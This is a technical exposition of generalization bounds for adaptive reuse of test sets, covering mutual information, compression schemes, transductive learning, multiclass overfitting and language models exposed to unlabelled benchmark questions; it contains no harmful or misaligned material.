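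### Noisy answers

Unlike a transcript count, mutual information reflects how noise reduces what the answers reveal. Suppose the server adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to each accuracy it computes on n test examples. A result by Mark Bun and Thomas Steinke, which Rogers and colleagues use, implies that k such answers reveal at most k/(2nσ²) nats, however the analyst chooses the queries. With a σ of 2 percentage points, 100 answers from 10,000 examples reveal at most 12.5 nats, or 18 bits. The average gap is then at most 2.5 percentage points.

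In general, the average gap is at most √k/(2nσ), so less noise allows more overfitting. Balancing the overfitting against the error from the noise again gives a total error of order k^(1/4)/√n, the same rate as differential privacy. Russo and Zou derive this rate this way for jointly normal statistics.

### Rare disasters

The average gap can be small even if the gap is occasionally very large. Suppose a test set has 10,000 examples whose labels are coin flips, and a faulty server publishes every label with probability 1%, regardless of the data, and otherwise returns nothing. The mutual information is 1% of 10,000 bits, or 100 bits. The bound on the average gap is then 5.9 points, and the true average is at most about half a point. But in the 1% of cases where the server publishes the labels, the developer can submit a model that scores 100% and has a true accuracy of 50%.

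A hundred exact yes-or-no answers also carry up to 100 bits, but by the transcript argument, the chance that they produce a 50-point gap is less than 10⁻²¹⁰⁰.

Dwork and colleagues mention this weakness when they introduce max-information. Suppose an event would have probability δ if the test set and the output were independent. They say that if the two share k bits of mutual information, the event's real probability can be as high as k / (2 · log₂(1/δ)). A model fixed in advance has a 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ chance of guessing all 10,000 coin flips correctly, so 100 bits can raise that chance to at least 0.5%, and the faulty server raises it to 1%.

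The probability can't go much higher. Smith gives an upper limit of (k + 1) / log₂(1/δ), which is 1.01% in this case. The limit holds because an event with real probability p contributes p · log₂(1/δ) bits to the mutual information, give or take one bit. An output that makes a nearly impossible event happen must reveal a great deal, but mutual information is an average, so that output adds to it only in proportion to how often it occurs.

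Smith's limit can be turned into a bound on the gap that holds with 95% probability, but the bound is loose. It is 7.9 points for eight bits of mutual information, compared with 2.1 for eight bits of transcript. The difference is larger for significance tests. Ten yes-or-no answers lower the usual p-value threshold from 0.05 to about 0.00005, but if a researcher knows only that the mutual information is at most ten bits, the threshold falls to 2⁻²²⁰, or about 6 × 10⁻⁶⁷.

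For the 100 random models, counting only the likely scores keeps most of the benefit of predictability without relying on an average. With probability above 99%, all 100 scores lie between 48% and 52%, which leaves 401 possible values for each, or 8.6 bits. Applying the union bound only to transcripts with every score in this range, and adding the small chance of a score outside it, gives a bound of 17.4 points with 95% probability. Approximate max-information also sets aside unlikely outputs. Smith notes that for many algorithms it is very close to the mutual information.

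### From an average to a confidence interval

Rogers and colleagues used mutual information to calculate margins of error for Gaussian noise. To get from the average gap of one model to a guarantee for every answer in a long series, they used a simpler version of the monitor that Bassily and colleagues invented.

Their monitor uses only one run of the analysis and picks the query whose answer is furthest from its true average. The true averages are properties of the population and reveal nothing about the sample, so the monitor's choice contains no more information about the sample than the answers do. The mutual-information bound holds for any way of choosing a query from the answers, so it holds for this worst query too.

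The rest of the proof turns the average into a probability. Rogers and colleagues first bound the average squared gap of the monitor's query by M/(4n), where

M = smallest value of (2I − ln(1 − λ)) / λ for λ between 0 and 1

and I is the total information in nats. For large I, M is only slightly more than 2I. Chebyshev's inequality then limits the chance that the gap is much larger than its typical size. Adding the noise itself, every one of the k answers is within

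τ = √( M / (2nβ) ) + σ · √( 2 · ln(4k/β) )

of the true average with probability at least 1 − β. (The theorem as printed halves the second term, which doesn't match the noise it assumes.)

With 10,000 examples, a failure probability of 0.05 and the best choice of σ, this margin is 14 points for ten queries, 25 for 100 and 45 for 1,000. Adding noise gives a smaller margin than splitting the data beyond about 190 queries, where both margins are about 29 points. At this failure probability, the margins are slightly smaller than those from Jung and colleagues' later formula.

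But the margins grow quickly when the analyst wants more certainty. The first term contains 1/√β, which reflects the problem of rare disasters. Lowering the failure probability β from 0.05 to 0.005 doubles the margin for 100 queries, from 25 to 50 points. Xu and Raginsky's own high-probability bound also depends heavily on β. Its proof applies the original monitor to about 1/β independent runs, and the information from all of them adds up, so the required sample size includes a term proportional to I/β. Jung and colleagues' formula depends much less on β.

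Rogers and colleagues also tested how much of the margin comes from a loose proof. They generated 5,000 examples, each a list of random plus and minus signs, and treated the last sign as a label. Their simulated analyst asked how well each of the other signs matched the label, then combined the noisy answers into the query that overfits most. Even after 50,000 queries, the proven bound on the typical error was at most 2.5 times the error this attack achieved. A better proof could therefore improve the worst-case margin only modestly at that size.

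Smaller margins require evidence that the analyst isn't overfitting so aggressively. Guess and Check, a method from the same researchers, tests each answer on a holdout and provides this evidence by counting transcripts. When they cut its failure probability from 0.05 to 0.005, its performance hardly changed. In another test, with 30,000 examples and 40,000 queries, the margin started at 6 points and widened by 40% after each failed check, up to a limit of 17 points. Only four checks failed, and the stated margin was almost always less than twice the largest actual error.

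### Pairing each example with a spare

Mutual information can be infinite even when overfitting is mild. Suppose each message in the test set comes with a measurement on a continuous scale, and the server reveals the largest one exactly. The answer has infinitely many decimal places and the test set determines all of them, so both the answer's entropy and the mutual information are infinite. But knowing this one value helps little in fitting 10,000 labels.

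In 2020, Thomas Steinke and Lydia Zakynthinou proposed conditional mutual information, a measure that avoids this problem. Its definition starts with 2n examples instead of n, arranged in n pairs. A coin flip for each pair decides which example goes into the test set and which is a spare. The conditional mutual information is how much, on average, someone who already knows all 2n examples learns about the coin flips from the server's output.

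This measure is never more than n bits, because the output can't reveal more than the results of n coin flips. The digits of the largest measurement no longer count, because the observer already knows every value that could appear and learns only about which examples the coins selected. The largest of the 2n measurements has an even chance of being in the test set. If it isn't, the next largest usually has an even chance, and so on, so the answer reveals at most two bits about the coin flips.

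The bound on the average gap follows from the earlier proof. A spare is a fresh example as far as the final model is concerned, so the average gap equals the average difference between the model's score on the test set and its score on the spares. If the output revealed nothing about the coins, each pair would be equally likely to raise or lower this difference. Each pair contributes between −1/n and 1/n, which leads to

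|average gap| ≤ √( 2 · CMI / n )

where CMI is the conditional mutual information in nats. Two bits and 10,000 examples give 1.7 points, whereas the original formula gives no bound at all.

For the same amount of information, the conditional mutual information bound is twice as large as the original. But conditional mutual information never exceeds ordinary mutual information, so switching to it at most doubles the bound.

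A finite measure doesn't always give a useful bound. In Smith's two-query attack, the digits of one average encode the whole dataset. An observer who knew the pairs could recover every coin flip, so the conditional mutual information would be the full 10,000 bits and the bound would exceed 100 points. Conditional mutual information is also an average, so a low value doesn't rule out rare but severe overfitting. For example, it is low for a server that usually reveals nothing but occasionally publishes the test set.

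### Rebuilding a model from a few examples

The largest measurement is harmless partly because it comes from just one example. Nick Littlestone and Manfred Warmuth developed this idea in their 1986 work on sample compression schemes, which select k of the n examples and build the final model from those alone. Smith illustrates this with a support vector machine, which separates two classes with a flat boundary. In d dimensions, d + 1 data points are enough to determine the boundary.

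A compression scheme describes the final model using k of the n test examples, whereas a short transcript identifies the model without reference to the test set. Each example may be a photograph that takes millions of bits to store, but its size doesn't matter because the guarantee concerns only the n − k examples that the scheme left out.

To see why, fix in advance which k positions in the test set to use, such as the 3rd, 17th and 402nd. The model built from the examples in those positions is independent of all the others, so Hoeffding's inequality applies to its score on the remaining n − k. The real scheme chooses the positions after examining the data, but there are only C(n, k) possible choices. The union bound then shows that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

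|gap on the remaining examples| ≤ √( (ln C(n, k) + ln(2/δ)) / (2(n − k)) )

Smith expresses the same idea in terms of information, saying that the selected examples reveal at most log₂ C(n, k) bits about the rest. With 10,000 examples and a failure probability of 0.05, the bound is 2.5 points for one selected example, 6.4 for ten and 16.8 for 100.

Suppose a server shows the developer of the spam filter the ten test messages on which the current version did worst. The developer may read them in full and build any new filter in response. If the developer learns nothing else about the test set, the new filter's gap on the other 9,990 messages is at most 6.4 points, slightly less than the 6.9 points for ten exact accuracies. If the developer receives both the ten messages and ten accuracies, the total is 244 bits and the bound rises to 9.3 points.

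In 2016, Rachel Cummings, Katrina Ligett and colleagues used compression schemes to obtain guarantees for adaptive analysis that hold even if an analyst studies the scheme's output and then looks for a query that overfits. Smith notes that these guarantees cover some tasks for which no differentially private algorithm exists. One is learning a cut-off on a continuous scale, where a scheme can return one of the data points as the cut-off. This exposes that data point completely, which differential privacy forbids, but it reveals at most log₂ n bits about the others, or 13.3 bits for a test set of 10,000.

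## When the algorithm sees the test points without their labels

Machine-learning competitions usually publish the test points without their labels. Blum and Hardt describe a valid submission as a list of labels, one per point, with no account of how the participant chose them. A participant in a spam competition with 10,000 test messages could therefore read them all, sort them into groups and train on their text before submitting anything. The creators of some benchmarks encourage such training. RAFT, a collection of text-classification tasks with 50 labelled examples each, supplies a larger unlabelled test set, and its creators invite participants to pretrain on it, as Dubey (2024) reports in *Evaluating the fairness of task-adaptive pretraining on unlabeled test data*.

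The transcript bound doesn't apply when the developer can see the test points. Its proof lists one final model for each possible transcript before anyone draws the test set, but a developer who sees the points may choose different models for different sets of messages, even when the ten accuracies are the same. Adding the messages to the transcript doesn't help, because writing out 10,000 messages takes millions of bits and the bound already exceeds 50 percentage points at about 7,200 bits.

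The bound can fail even if the developer makes no queries. Suppose the task is to say whether a 20-digit number is odd or even, and the test set contains 10,000 such numbers chosen at random. The developer knows the rule but builds a model that answers correctly only if its input is on the published list of test numbers. The model scores 100% on the test set, but its true accuracy is the chance that a fresh number is on the list, about 10⁻¹⁶. With no queries, the transcript bound would have limited the gap between test score and true accuracy to 1.4 percentage points.

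A developer could pay people to label the 10,000 published test messages and submit those labels as predictions. The submission might score very well even though the developer has no working spam filter.

The Ladder's guarantee has the same limitation. Blum and Hardt assume in their proof that each classifier depends only on earlier classifiers and scores, although the competitions they describe publish the unlabelled test points. They do mention the issue for an earlier algorithm by Dwork and colleagues, which works only if the organiser withholds the whole test set, not just the labels.

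### Treating the points as given

Feldman and colleagues' theorem on problems with many classes lets the algorithm see the test points. They treat only the labels as random and assume that every label is equally likely at every point. The derivation below extends their argument to labels with any probabilities, a version they don't state.

Take the points x₁, …, xₙ as given. The examples are independent draws, so their labels remain independent once the points are known, but the probabilities differ from point to point. Perhaps 99% of people would call message 3 spam, and only 60% would say the same of message 17. Let pᵢ be the probability that a newly drawn label for xᵢ agrees with the model's. The model's conditional accuracy on the given points is

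(p₁ + … + pₙ) / n

This is the score one would expect if someone labelled the same 10,000 messages again from scratch.

Now choose any possible transcript. Together with the points, the training data and the developer's random choices, it determines the final model's label for every test point. This list of labels doesn't depend on the true ones, so whether it is right on message 3 is independent of whether it is right on message 17. The chances of being right differ between messages, but Hoeffding's inequality doesn't require them to be equal. For each transcript, the score therefore differs from the conditional accuracy by more than α with probability at most 2 · exp(−2nα²). With b bits of answers there are at most 2ᵇ transcripts, and the union bound shows that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

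|score − conditional accuracy on the given points| ≤ √( (b · ln 2 + ln(2/δ)) / (2n) )

The right side is the same as before, so ten accuracies from 10,000 examples still give a bound of 6.9 points. On the left side, conditional accuracy replaces true accuracy. The bound holds for every set of points, so it also holds when the points are random.

The developer may use any outside help that is independent of the official labels given the points. This includes labels from paid labellers who haven't seen the official ones. The same fix works for the Ladder, whose displayed score then tracks the best conditional accuracy on the published points.

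### A label part and a point part

The gap is now the sum of two differences:

gap = (score − conditional accuracy) + (conditional accuracy − true accuracy)

The label part, in the first pair of brackets, measures how well the model fits the labels these points happened to receive. The point part, in the second pair, measures how much better the model does on these points than on fresh ones. The table gives both parts for four extreme models, calculated for two equally common classes. All values are averages, with accuracies in per cent and the two parts in percentage points.

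| How the labels arise | What the model does | Score | Conditional accuracy | True accuracy | Label part | Point part |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A known rule without exceptions | Follows the rule on the given points and reverses it elsewhere | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Coin flips | Memorises the test labels | 100 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| A rule that holds 90% of the time | Memorises the test labels and follows the rule elsewhere | 100 | 82 | 90 | 18 | −8 |
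| An unknown rule without exceptions | Memorises the test labels and guesses elsewhere | 100 | 100 | 50 | 0 | 50 |

Statisticians have long made a similar distinction in regression. They call a model's error on new labels for the old points its fixed-X error, and its error on entirely new examples its random-X error. *Optimism* is the average amount by which the fixed-X error exceeds the error on the labels already used. *From Fixed-X to Random-X Regression* (2017) gives a standard formula for it when the error is the squared difference between prediction and label:

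optimism = (2/n) · [ Cov(L₁, h(x₁)) + … + Cov(Lₙ, h(xₙ)) ]

Here Lᵢ is the label of point xᵢ, h(xᵢ) is the model's prediction, and the covariance measures how strongly the two vary together. If labels and predictions are all 0 or 1, the squared difference is 1 for a mistake and 0 otherwise, so the formula also gives the average label part for a classifier. A model that memorises labels set by coin flips has a covariance of 1/4 at every point, which gives the 50 points in the table. If the test labels haven't influenced the predictions, every covariance is zero, and so is the average label part.

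The two parts can have opposite signs. In the third row, the model has memorised the labels of some messages that are exceptions to the rule, and new labels for those messages would usually contradict the memorised ones. The model therefore does worse on the given points with new labels than on fresh points, where it follows the rule. *Revisiting Optimism and Model Complexity in the Wake of Overparameterized Machine Learning* (2024) discusses a similar case in regression, where a model fits every training value exactly and still predicts fresh examples almost as well as possible when the dataset is large.

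In the last row, the developer has learned all 10,000 labels through queries and can only recite them. This is plainly overfitting, yet the label part is zero because labelling the same points again would produce the same labels. The number of bits revealed about the labels limits only the label part, not the whole gap. If a task has a single correct answer for every input, the whole gap is in the point part.

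The bound is more useful if the probabilities are read as the developer's own uncertainty about the labels, as Feldman and colleagues suggest for their random labels. It then limits how far a model's score can exceed the accuracy the developer would have expected of the same predictions before receiving any answers. This requires that learning one label wouldn't change the developer's opinion about another, which may be reasonable for unrelated borderline messages, but not when an unknown rule governs all of them.

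### When the point part is small

The point part vanishes if the labels are coin flips, because every model is 50% accurate on any set of points. In Dwork and colleagues' experiment with random labels, the analyst's 3,200 keep-or-drop decisions gave a bound of 33 percentage points. That bound would have held even if the analyst had seen all the test attributes in advance, as long as the test labels influenced the classifier only through those decisions.

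The point part can be large even when the labels are unrelated to the points. Suppose each message has a 60% chance of being spam, whatever it says. A filter that calls every message it was given spam and every other message legitimate has a conditional accuracy of 60% and a true accuracy of 40%, so its point part is 20 percentage points. If the chance of spam is instead between 48% and 52% for every message, any filter's conditional and true accuracies both lie in that range, so the point part is at most 4 percentage points.

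On more predictable tasks, the developer has to limit the influence of the test points another way, for example by choosing every model from a simple class fixed before anyone draws the test set, such as a list of 1,000 models. The usual bound for such a class, 2.3 percentage points in this case, then applies to the whole gap, however the developer uses the test points and their labels.

Another option is to count the information the developer takes from the unlabeled test points. Suppose the developer uses them only to pick one of 1,000 preprocessing settings, such as how many rare words to drop. Recording that choice takes ten bits. The choice and the transcript together determine the final model, so the original counting proof applies to the whole gap. After ten accuracies, the bound rises from 6.9 to 7.2 percentage points.

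Analysts often rescale their variables, or discard those that vary little, before they set data aside for validation. Moscovich and Rosset (2019), in *On the cross-validation bias due to unsupervised preprocessing*, studied three such procedures and found that they can bias the estimated performance substantially, in either direction. None of the three uses the labels of the validation examples, so the label part is zero on average and the bias comes from the points. However, a popular statistics textbook that Dubey quotes says that this kind of screening gives the chosen variables no unfair advantage.

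Fresh points can reveal a large point part, even without labels. Suppose a developer has a reference filter, built before the test points became available, and a final filter built afterwards. Two filters' accuracies on any set of messages can differ by at most the share of messages on which they disagree. It follows that

point part of the final filter ≤ point part of the reference filter + disagreement on the given points + disagreement on fresh points

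If the final filter and the reference filter disagree on 2% of the test messages and on 3% of another 10,000 unlabelled messages, the final filter's point part is at most 7.7 points with 95% probability. This bound allows for sampling error in both the reference filter's point part and the disagreement rate on the fresh messages. The check would detect the odd-or-even model, which gives the same answers as the correct rule on every published number and on almost no others.

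An organiser can avoid this problem by keeping the test points secret and asking participants to submit programs. The transcript bound then applies to the whole gap.

### Information about the labels, given the points

The bounds for randomised answers carry over in the same way. These versions are again derived from the earlier proofs, although Feldman and colleagues remark that their theorem extends to max-information.

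Let X be the test points, L the list of their labels and Y everything the server returns. For max-information, compare the probability of each possible list of labels before and after the developer sees Y, with the points known in both cases. If Y has β-approximate max-information of at most k bits for every set of points, then with probability at least 1 − δ,

|label part| ≤ √( (k · ln 2 + ln(2/(δ − β))) / (2n) )

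Differential privacy can still limit k. The proof for private algorithms needs independent data, and the labels remain independent once the points are known. The server only has to ensure that changing one label, with the points fixed, multiplies the probability of any result by at most e^ε. An ε of 0.01 still limits k to 3.1 bits, which limits the label part to 1.7 points. The organiser can publish every test message in full without weakening this guarantee.

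For mutual information, the relevant quantity is I(L; Y | X), the average amount that Y reveals about the labels to someone who already knows the points. (This differs from the conditional mutual information of Steinke and Zakynthinou, whose observer knows a set of paired examples, labels included.) For any given points, the Donsker–Varadhan argument bounds the average label part exactly as it bounded the average gap. Averaging over the points gives

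|average label part| ≤ √( I(L; Y | X) / (2n) )

with the information in nats. A hundred accuracies with Gaussian noise of 2 percentage points, for example, limit the average label part to 2.5 points, just as they limited the average gap when the points were hidden.

The ordinary mutual information between a final model W and the test set splits into information about the points and further information about the labels:

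I(X, L; W) = I(X; W) + I(L; W | X)

For the odd-or-even model, the second term is zero because the numbers determine their own labels. The first is about 544,000 bits. Anyone who can run the model on every 20-digit number can work out which 10,000 are in the test set, and recording that set takes this many bits. Xu and Raginsky's bound counts both terms and comes to more than 400 percentage points here, which is useless, although the bound is still valid, unlike one based on counting the answers.

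### When accuracy on the given points is the goal

In transductive learning, a problem Vladimir Vapnik formulated in 1982, the learner receives labelled training examples together with unlabelled points and has to label those points. For example, a biologist may need predictions for the nodes of one known network, or a search company may need scores for documents it already holds. Cortes, Mohri and colleagues (2009) stress in *Stability Analysis and Learning Bounds for Transductive Regression Algorithms* that no other test points will ever matter. The biologist therefore has no reason to worry about the point part.

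Derbeko, El-Yaniv and Meir (2011), in *Explicit Learning Curves for Transduction and Application to Clustering and Compression Algorithms*, measure success by a model's error rate on a given set of points, averaged over newly drawn labels. This is conditional accuracy expressed as an error rate. Following Vapnik, they start with a fixed pool of points, label a random selection and ask how well the learner does on the rest. Only the selection is random, so their analysis needs no assumption about where the pool came from.

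In this setting, called transduction, the learner may use the unlabelled points freely. Two models that label the pool identically count as one, so a pool of N points in two classes has at most 2ᴺ different models. Some bounds are tighter for models that were given a high weight in advance. *Transductive Rademacher Complexity and its Applications* (2014) explains that a transductive learner can set those weights after seeing the unlabelled pool, whereas in ordinary learning they must be fixed before any data arrive.

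In this setting, description length can be measured as the number of bits needed to communicate the labels to someone who already has the unlabelled data. *PAC-MDL Bounds* (Blum and Langford, 2003) relates several classical bounds to this number. *An Objective Evaluation Criterion for Clustering* (Banerjee and Langford, 2004) uses the same idea to measure how much a clustering helps with classification. A clustering algorithm sorts all the points into groups without using labels, and each group then takes the most common label among its training examples. With two classes and 50 groups, 50 bits are enough to describe the labels assigned to all the points, however many there are.

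The bound compares a labelling's errors with errors scattered at random. Suppose a labelling described in s bits makes a errors on the training points and b on the test points. Let p be the probability that at least b errors would land on test points if a + b errors were scattered at random over the whole pool. With probability at least 1 − δ, every labelling in the description language has p ≥ 2⁻ˢ · δ. For example, with 10,000 labelled messages, 10,000 unlabelled ones, 50 groups and δ = 0.05, a labelling that is wrong on 5% of the labelled messages is wrong on at most about 7.9% of the unlabelled ones.

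Any choice the analyst makes using the labels lengthens the description. For example, using them to pick the best of 16 random starting points for the clustering algorithm adds four bits.

The same reasoning applies to a competition that publishes one pool of points and scores only a hidden random selection of them during the contest. In the Kaggle competition that Blum and Hardt studied, the public leaderboard used 3,600 of the 12,000 published test examples. Each possible transcript leads to one labelling of all 12,000, regardless of which examples count towards the public score. Hoeffding's inequality also covers random selections from a fixed pool, as Derbeko and colleagues explain. One can therefore derive a transcript bound for the difference between accuracy on the n public examples and accuracy on the whole pool of N. Multiplying it by N/(N − n) gives a bound for the difference between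 the public and private scores:

|public score − private score| ≤ N/(N − n) · √( (b · ln 2 + ln(2/δ)) / (2n) )

If the public leaderboard had reported ten accuracies, this bound would be 15.6 points. Unlike the bound on the label part, it remains meaningful when every point has a single correct label. A participant who memorises the public labels and guesses the rest will do much worse on the private examples, but a few bits of answers don't reveal enough to memorise those labels. A participant who instead has the whole pool labelled by hand will do well on both leaderboards, and neither score will indicate how the model would perform on fresh messages.

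Tang and Liu (2023), in *Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds for Transductive Learning and its Applications*, prove similar results with mutual information. They treat every point and label as fixed and let Z record the random selection of labelled points. If the selection contains m points and u points remain, then for losses between 0 and 1,

|average difference in loss| ≤ √( C · I(W; Z) · (m + u) / (2mu) )

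where C is very close to 1 for large samples. The final model W can overfit only by depending on which points were selected. As u grows, the bound approaches Xu and Raginsky's formula for ordinary learning.

With Kaggle's split and ten exact accuracies, Tang and Liu's formula limits the average difference between the public and private scores to 12.7 points. They also give a high-probability bound, based on Bassily and colleagues' monitor. This bound divides the information by the failure probability, so at 95% confidence it exceeds 100 points here, compared with the 15.6 points obtained by counting transcripts.

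Seeing the test points doesn't necessarily make them easier to label. Tolstikhin and Lopez-Paz (2016) proved in *Minimax Lower Bounds for Realizable Transductive Classification* that, when some model in the learner's class makes no errors, a learner who sees the test points still needs about as many labelled examples in the worst case as one who ignores them. Seeing the points can still help on a particular task, for instance if they fall into clear groups that match the labels.

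### Language models that have seen the questions

A language model's training data may include a benchmark's questions without their answers. According to Dubey, Google intentionally trained Gemma 2 on prompts from the LMSYS benchmark.

Dubey tested whether such exposure inflates scores, using 25 text-classification tasks and two older language models, BERT and GPT-2. For each task, Dubey drew a test set of 50 to 500 texts, an equally large set of other unlabelled texts, and 50 or 100 labelled training examples. Dubey trained one copy of the language model on the test texts without their labels, a second on the other unlabelled texts, and a third on neither, then trained all three on the same labelled examples and scored them on the test set. Dubey repeated this with 20 to 100 random draws per task, depending on the size of the test set, and evaluated 81,000 models in all.

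The first two copies were trained on the same number of texts of the same kind, so on average they have the same true accuracy. Neither copy was trained using the test labels, so the average label part is zero. Any consistent difference between their scores must then be a point part.

Dubey found that training on the unlabelled test texts did not inflate accuracy. Training on unlabelled texts that weren't in the test set raised accuracy by an average of 2.2 to 6.3 points, depending on the model and the sample sizes. Using the test texts instead changed the average by between −0.39 and +0.48 points. Averaged over all settings, the difference was positive on 12 tasks and negative on 13, and it was less than one point on every task. The result was the same when Dubey deliberately overtrained GPT-2 on the unlabelled texts, and when Mistral 7B, a larger model, trained on complete prompts that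 listed the possible answers.

Repeating the draws mattered because, with 500 test texts and 100 training examples, an analysis based on one draw per task would have shown a significant bias in one direction or the other 47% of the time.

These results fit the theory, which allows a large point part but doesn't predict one. A model can produce a large point part only by treating the given points differently from similar ones, and training it to predict the words of a text does little to cause that difference. Dubey didn't test methods that use the points more directly, such as reading the test texts and designing a remedy for the hard ones, or training on labels that another model has guessed for them. The experiments also didn't cover test texts included in a language model's initial training. If Mistral 7B's initial training already included some of the data, the measured effect could be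 too small.

Exposure can also make comparisons between models misleading without creating a gap between scores on the test set and on fresh examples. A model that has trained on a benchmark's texts may score several points higher than one that hasn't, and would keep this advantage on fresh examples of the same kind. Dubey warns that the advantage may not extend to real-world tasks.

Contamination tests may not distinguish models that saw only the test questions from models that also saw the answers. Dubey applied one such test, by Yonatan Oren and colleagues, to versions of Mistral 7B trained on unlabelled news articles. It flagged the version trained on the test articles (p = 0.015) but not the version trained on other articles (p = 0.33). Training on the test articles had not measurably raised the flagged version's score.

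In practice, questions often leak together with their answers. *Infini-gram mini* (2025) describes a search system for internet-scale text, which its developers used to look for benchmark entries. A large majority of the contaminated entries they found included both the question and the answer. Some benchmarks had taken their questions from the internet, and in other cases blogs and papers had quoted an entry as an example. The developers think questions alone could also inflate scores, but they didn't measure this. When the answers leak too, the model can learn test labels without any query, so even the bound on the label part no longer holds.

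## Why many classes make overfitting harder

The worked examples so far have involved two classes, but many benchmarks have more, such as ImageNet with 1,000. The transcript bound is the same for any number of classes. After ten exact accuracies from 50,000 test points, the size of ImageNet's test set, it is 3.3 percentage points. Feldman and colleagues proved a bound that shrinks as the number of classes grows.

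Overfitting is harder with many classes because luck adds less to a score when there are more wrong labels to choose from. With two classes, someone who guesses 50,000 labels at random gets about 25,000 right, and chance typically moves that number by 112. With 1,000 classes, they get about 50 right, and chance typically moves that number by 7.

### The theorem

Suppose there are m classes and each test point's label is equally likely to be any of them, independently of the other labels. The analyst may see the points, receives k exact accuracies and then submits a final model. Every model has a true accuracy of 1/m, on the given points as well as on fresh ones, so the whole gap is the score minus 1/m. Let

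b = k · ln(n + 1) + ln(1/δ)

Theorem 3.1 states that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

gap of the final model < 2 · max{ √(b/(nm)), b/n }

Uniformly random labels represent the case where the analyst knows nothing about the right answers. *Optimal multiclass overfitting by sequence reconstruction from Hamming queries* (Acharya and Suresh, 2019) shows that this is also the hardest case to attack. An analyst can rename the classes at random, separately for each point, which makes any set of labels look uniform. The best average score an attack can guarantee on every possible test set therefore equals the best average score on uniform labels.

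### The proof

The proof differs from the two-class argument only in the chance that each label is right. Each possible transcript still leads to one fixed list of labels for the test points, and each label on the list has a 1/m chance of being right, independently of the others.

Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance of a gap of ε or more to exp(−2nε²), whatever the number of classes. Feldman and colleagues use a Chernoff bound instead, which takes that number into account:

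P(gap ≥ ε) ≤ exp( −mnε² / (2 + mε) )

A guess that is right with probability 1/m has a variance of (1/m)(1 − 1/m). This is 1/4 for two classes and close to 1/m for many. Hoeffding's inequality has to allow for a variance of 1/4 every time. In the Chernoff bound, the exponent for a small gap is about mnε²/2, so it grows with the number of classes. (The paper states this inequality only for gaps below 1/m, but it also holds for larger ones, which the proof needs.)

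The rest is the usual count. There are at most (n + 1)ᵏ transcripts, so the chance of a gap of ε or more is at most (n + 1)ᵏ times the Chernoff bound. This product is at most δ if the exponent is at least b in size, which leaves two cases to check:

- If b/n is less than 1/m, the theorem sets ε to 2√(b/(nm)), which is less than 2/m. Then 2 + mε is less than 4, and the exponent is at least mnε²/4 = b.
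- If b/n is at least 1/m, the theorem sets ε to 2b/n, which is at least 2/m. Then 2 + mε is at most 2mε, and the exponent is at least nε/2 = b.

The proof uses the number of classes only to calculate the chance that a guess is right, so it adapts easily to other measures of success. Xu and Liu's *Characterization of Overfitting in Robust Multiclass Classification* applies it to robust accuracy, which counts a point as correct only if the model also gives the right label to every slightly altered version of it. A guess then succeeds with probability C/m, where C is at most 1, and the same two cases follow.

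### An example with 50,000 points

With 50,000 points, ten accuracies and a failure probability of 0.05, b is 111.2. The table compares Theorem 3.1 with two other ways of bounding the chance of a large gap for each transcript. The last column uses the sharper inequality that Bertran and colleagues apply to their agents' models:

P(gap ≥ ε) ≤ exp( −n · KL(1/m + ε ‖ 1/m) )

where KL(p ‖ q) = p · ln(p/q) + (1 − p) · ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)). All three columns count transcripts in the same way, and the bounds are in percentage points.

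| Classes | Hoeffding's inequality | Theorem 3.1 | Sharper inequality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.3 | 6.7 | 3.3 |
| 10 | 3.3 | 3.0 | 2.1 |
| 100 | 3.3 | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| 1,000 | 3.3 | 0.4 | 0.3 |

For two classes, the bound in Theorem 3.1 is twice as large as the older bound, because the proof loses some precision to get a simple formula. It is smaller than the older bound only when there are more than eight classes. The sharper inequality is never worse than either bound, but it gives no simple formula for the gap, so one has to solve for ε numerically.

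Acharya and Suresh show that no bound can improve on Theorem 3.1 by more than constant and logarithmic factors. Those factors can still matter. For a single accuracy, they replaced the count of transcripts with a direct calculation, and found that the average gap is at most

½ · √( 1 / (n(m − 1)) )

For two classes and 50,000 test examples, this is 0.22 percentage points. The version of Theorem 3.1 for average gaps gives 2.9. Acharya and Suresh leave open whether a similar improvement is possible for more than one accuracy.

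### Where the two regimes meet

While b is less than n/m, the bound is proportional to 1/√m, so quadrupling the number of classes halves it. When b is larger, the bound is 2b/n, which doesn't depend on the number of classes. At b = n/m, both formulas give a bound of 2/m on the gap. A gap that large would make the final score three times the score from guessing.

With 50,000 test points and ten classes, the analyst reaches the second regime after 462 accuracies, when the bound is 20 percentage points. This happens after 46 accuracies with 100 classes and after five with 1,000. With two classes, the formulas don't meet until the bound is 100 percentage points, so the second regime is irrelevant. The table's bound of 0.4 percentage points for 1,000 classes is already in the second regime. After ten accuracies, increasing the number of classes beyond about 450 doesn't lower the bound.

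When right guesses are rare, how fast the exponent grows depends on the size of the gap. A gap much smaller than 1/m is an ordinary fluctuation, and doubling it roughly quadruples the exponent. A gap much larger than 1/m requires many separate lucky guesses, each of which makes the result less likely by a similar factor, so the exponent grows only in proportion to the gap. In this regime, each additional reported accuracy raises the bound by 2 · ln(n + 1) right answers, or about 22 of the 50,000. Feldman and colleagues note that, apart from the logarithm, the analyst needs about one query for each additional right answer.

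### Why the gain exceeds the information in a label

In the first regime, the number of queries needed to reach a given gap grows in proportion to the number of classes, m. Feldman and colleagues point out that this is faster growth than the information in the labels would suggest, because a label carries only log₂ m bits. Going from two classes to 1,000 raises the information per label from one bit to about ten, but under the theorem, the same small gap takes 500 times as many queries.

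The difference comes from the chance that a fixed list of labels beats guessing by ε, which the sharper inequality bounds. If that chance is 2⁻ᵗ, an analyst needs roughly t bits of answers before at least one of the lists they could end up with is likely to be that good. The table gives these figures for 50,000 test points.

| Classes | Bits for a gap of 0.1 points | Bits for a gap of 1 point | Bits to get every label right |
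|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.14 | 14 | 50,000 |
| 10 | 0.40 | 39 | 166,000 |
| 100 | 3.5 | 282 | 332,000 |
| 1,000 | 28 | 1,185 | 498,000 |

An analyst who wants a perfect score has to learn every label, so the last column grows only by a factor of ten, in line with the information per label. For a small gap, the analyst only needs a list that matches the true labels slightly more often than usual, without knowing any particular label. The information required depends on how rare such lists are. A gap of 0.1 points means 50 extra right answers, and with two classes, about one random list in three has a gap that large. Only about one in three billion does with 1,000 classes, because guessing yields 50 right answers and the analyst needs 100.

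The theorem leaves out a second advantage of having many classes. It counts every accuracy score as 15.6 bits of information, but a random guesser's score has an entropy of about 8.9 bits with two classes and only 4.9 bits with 1,000.

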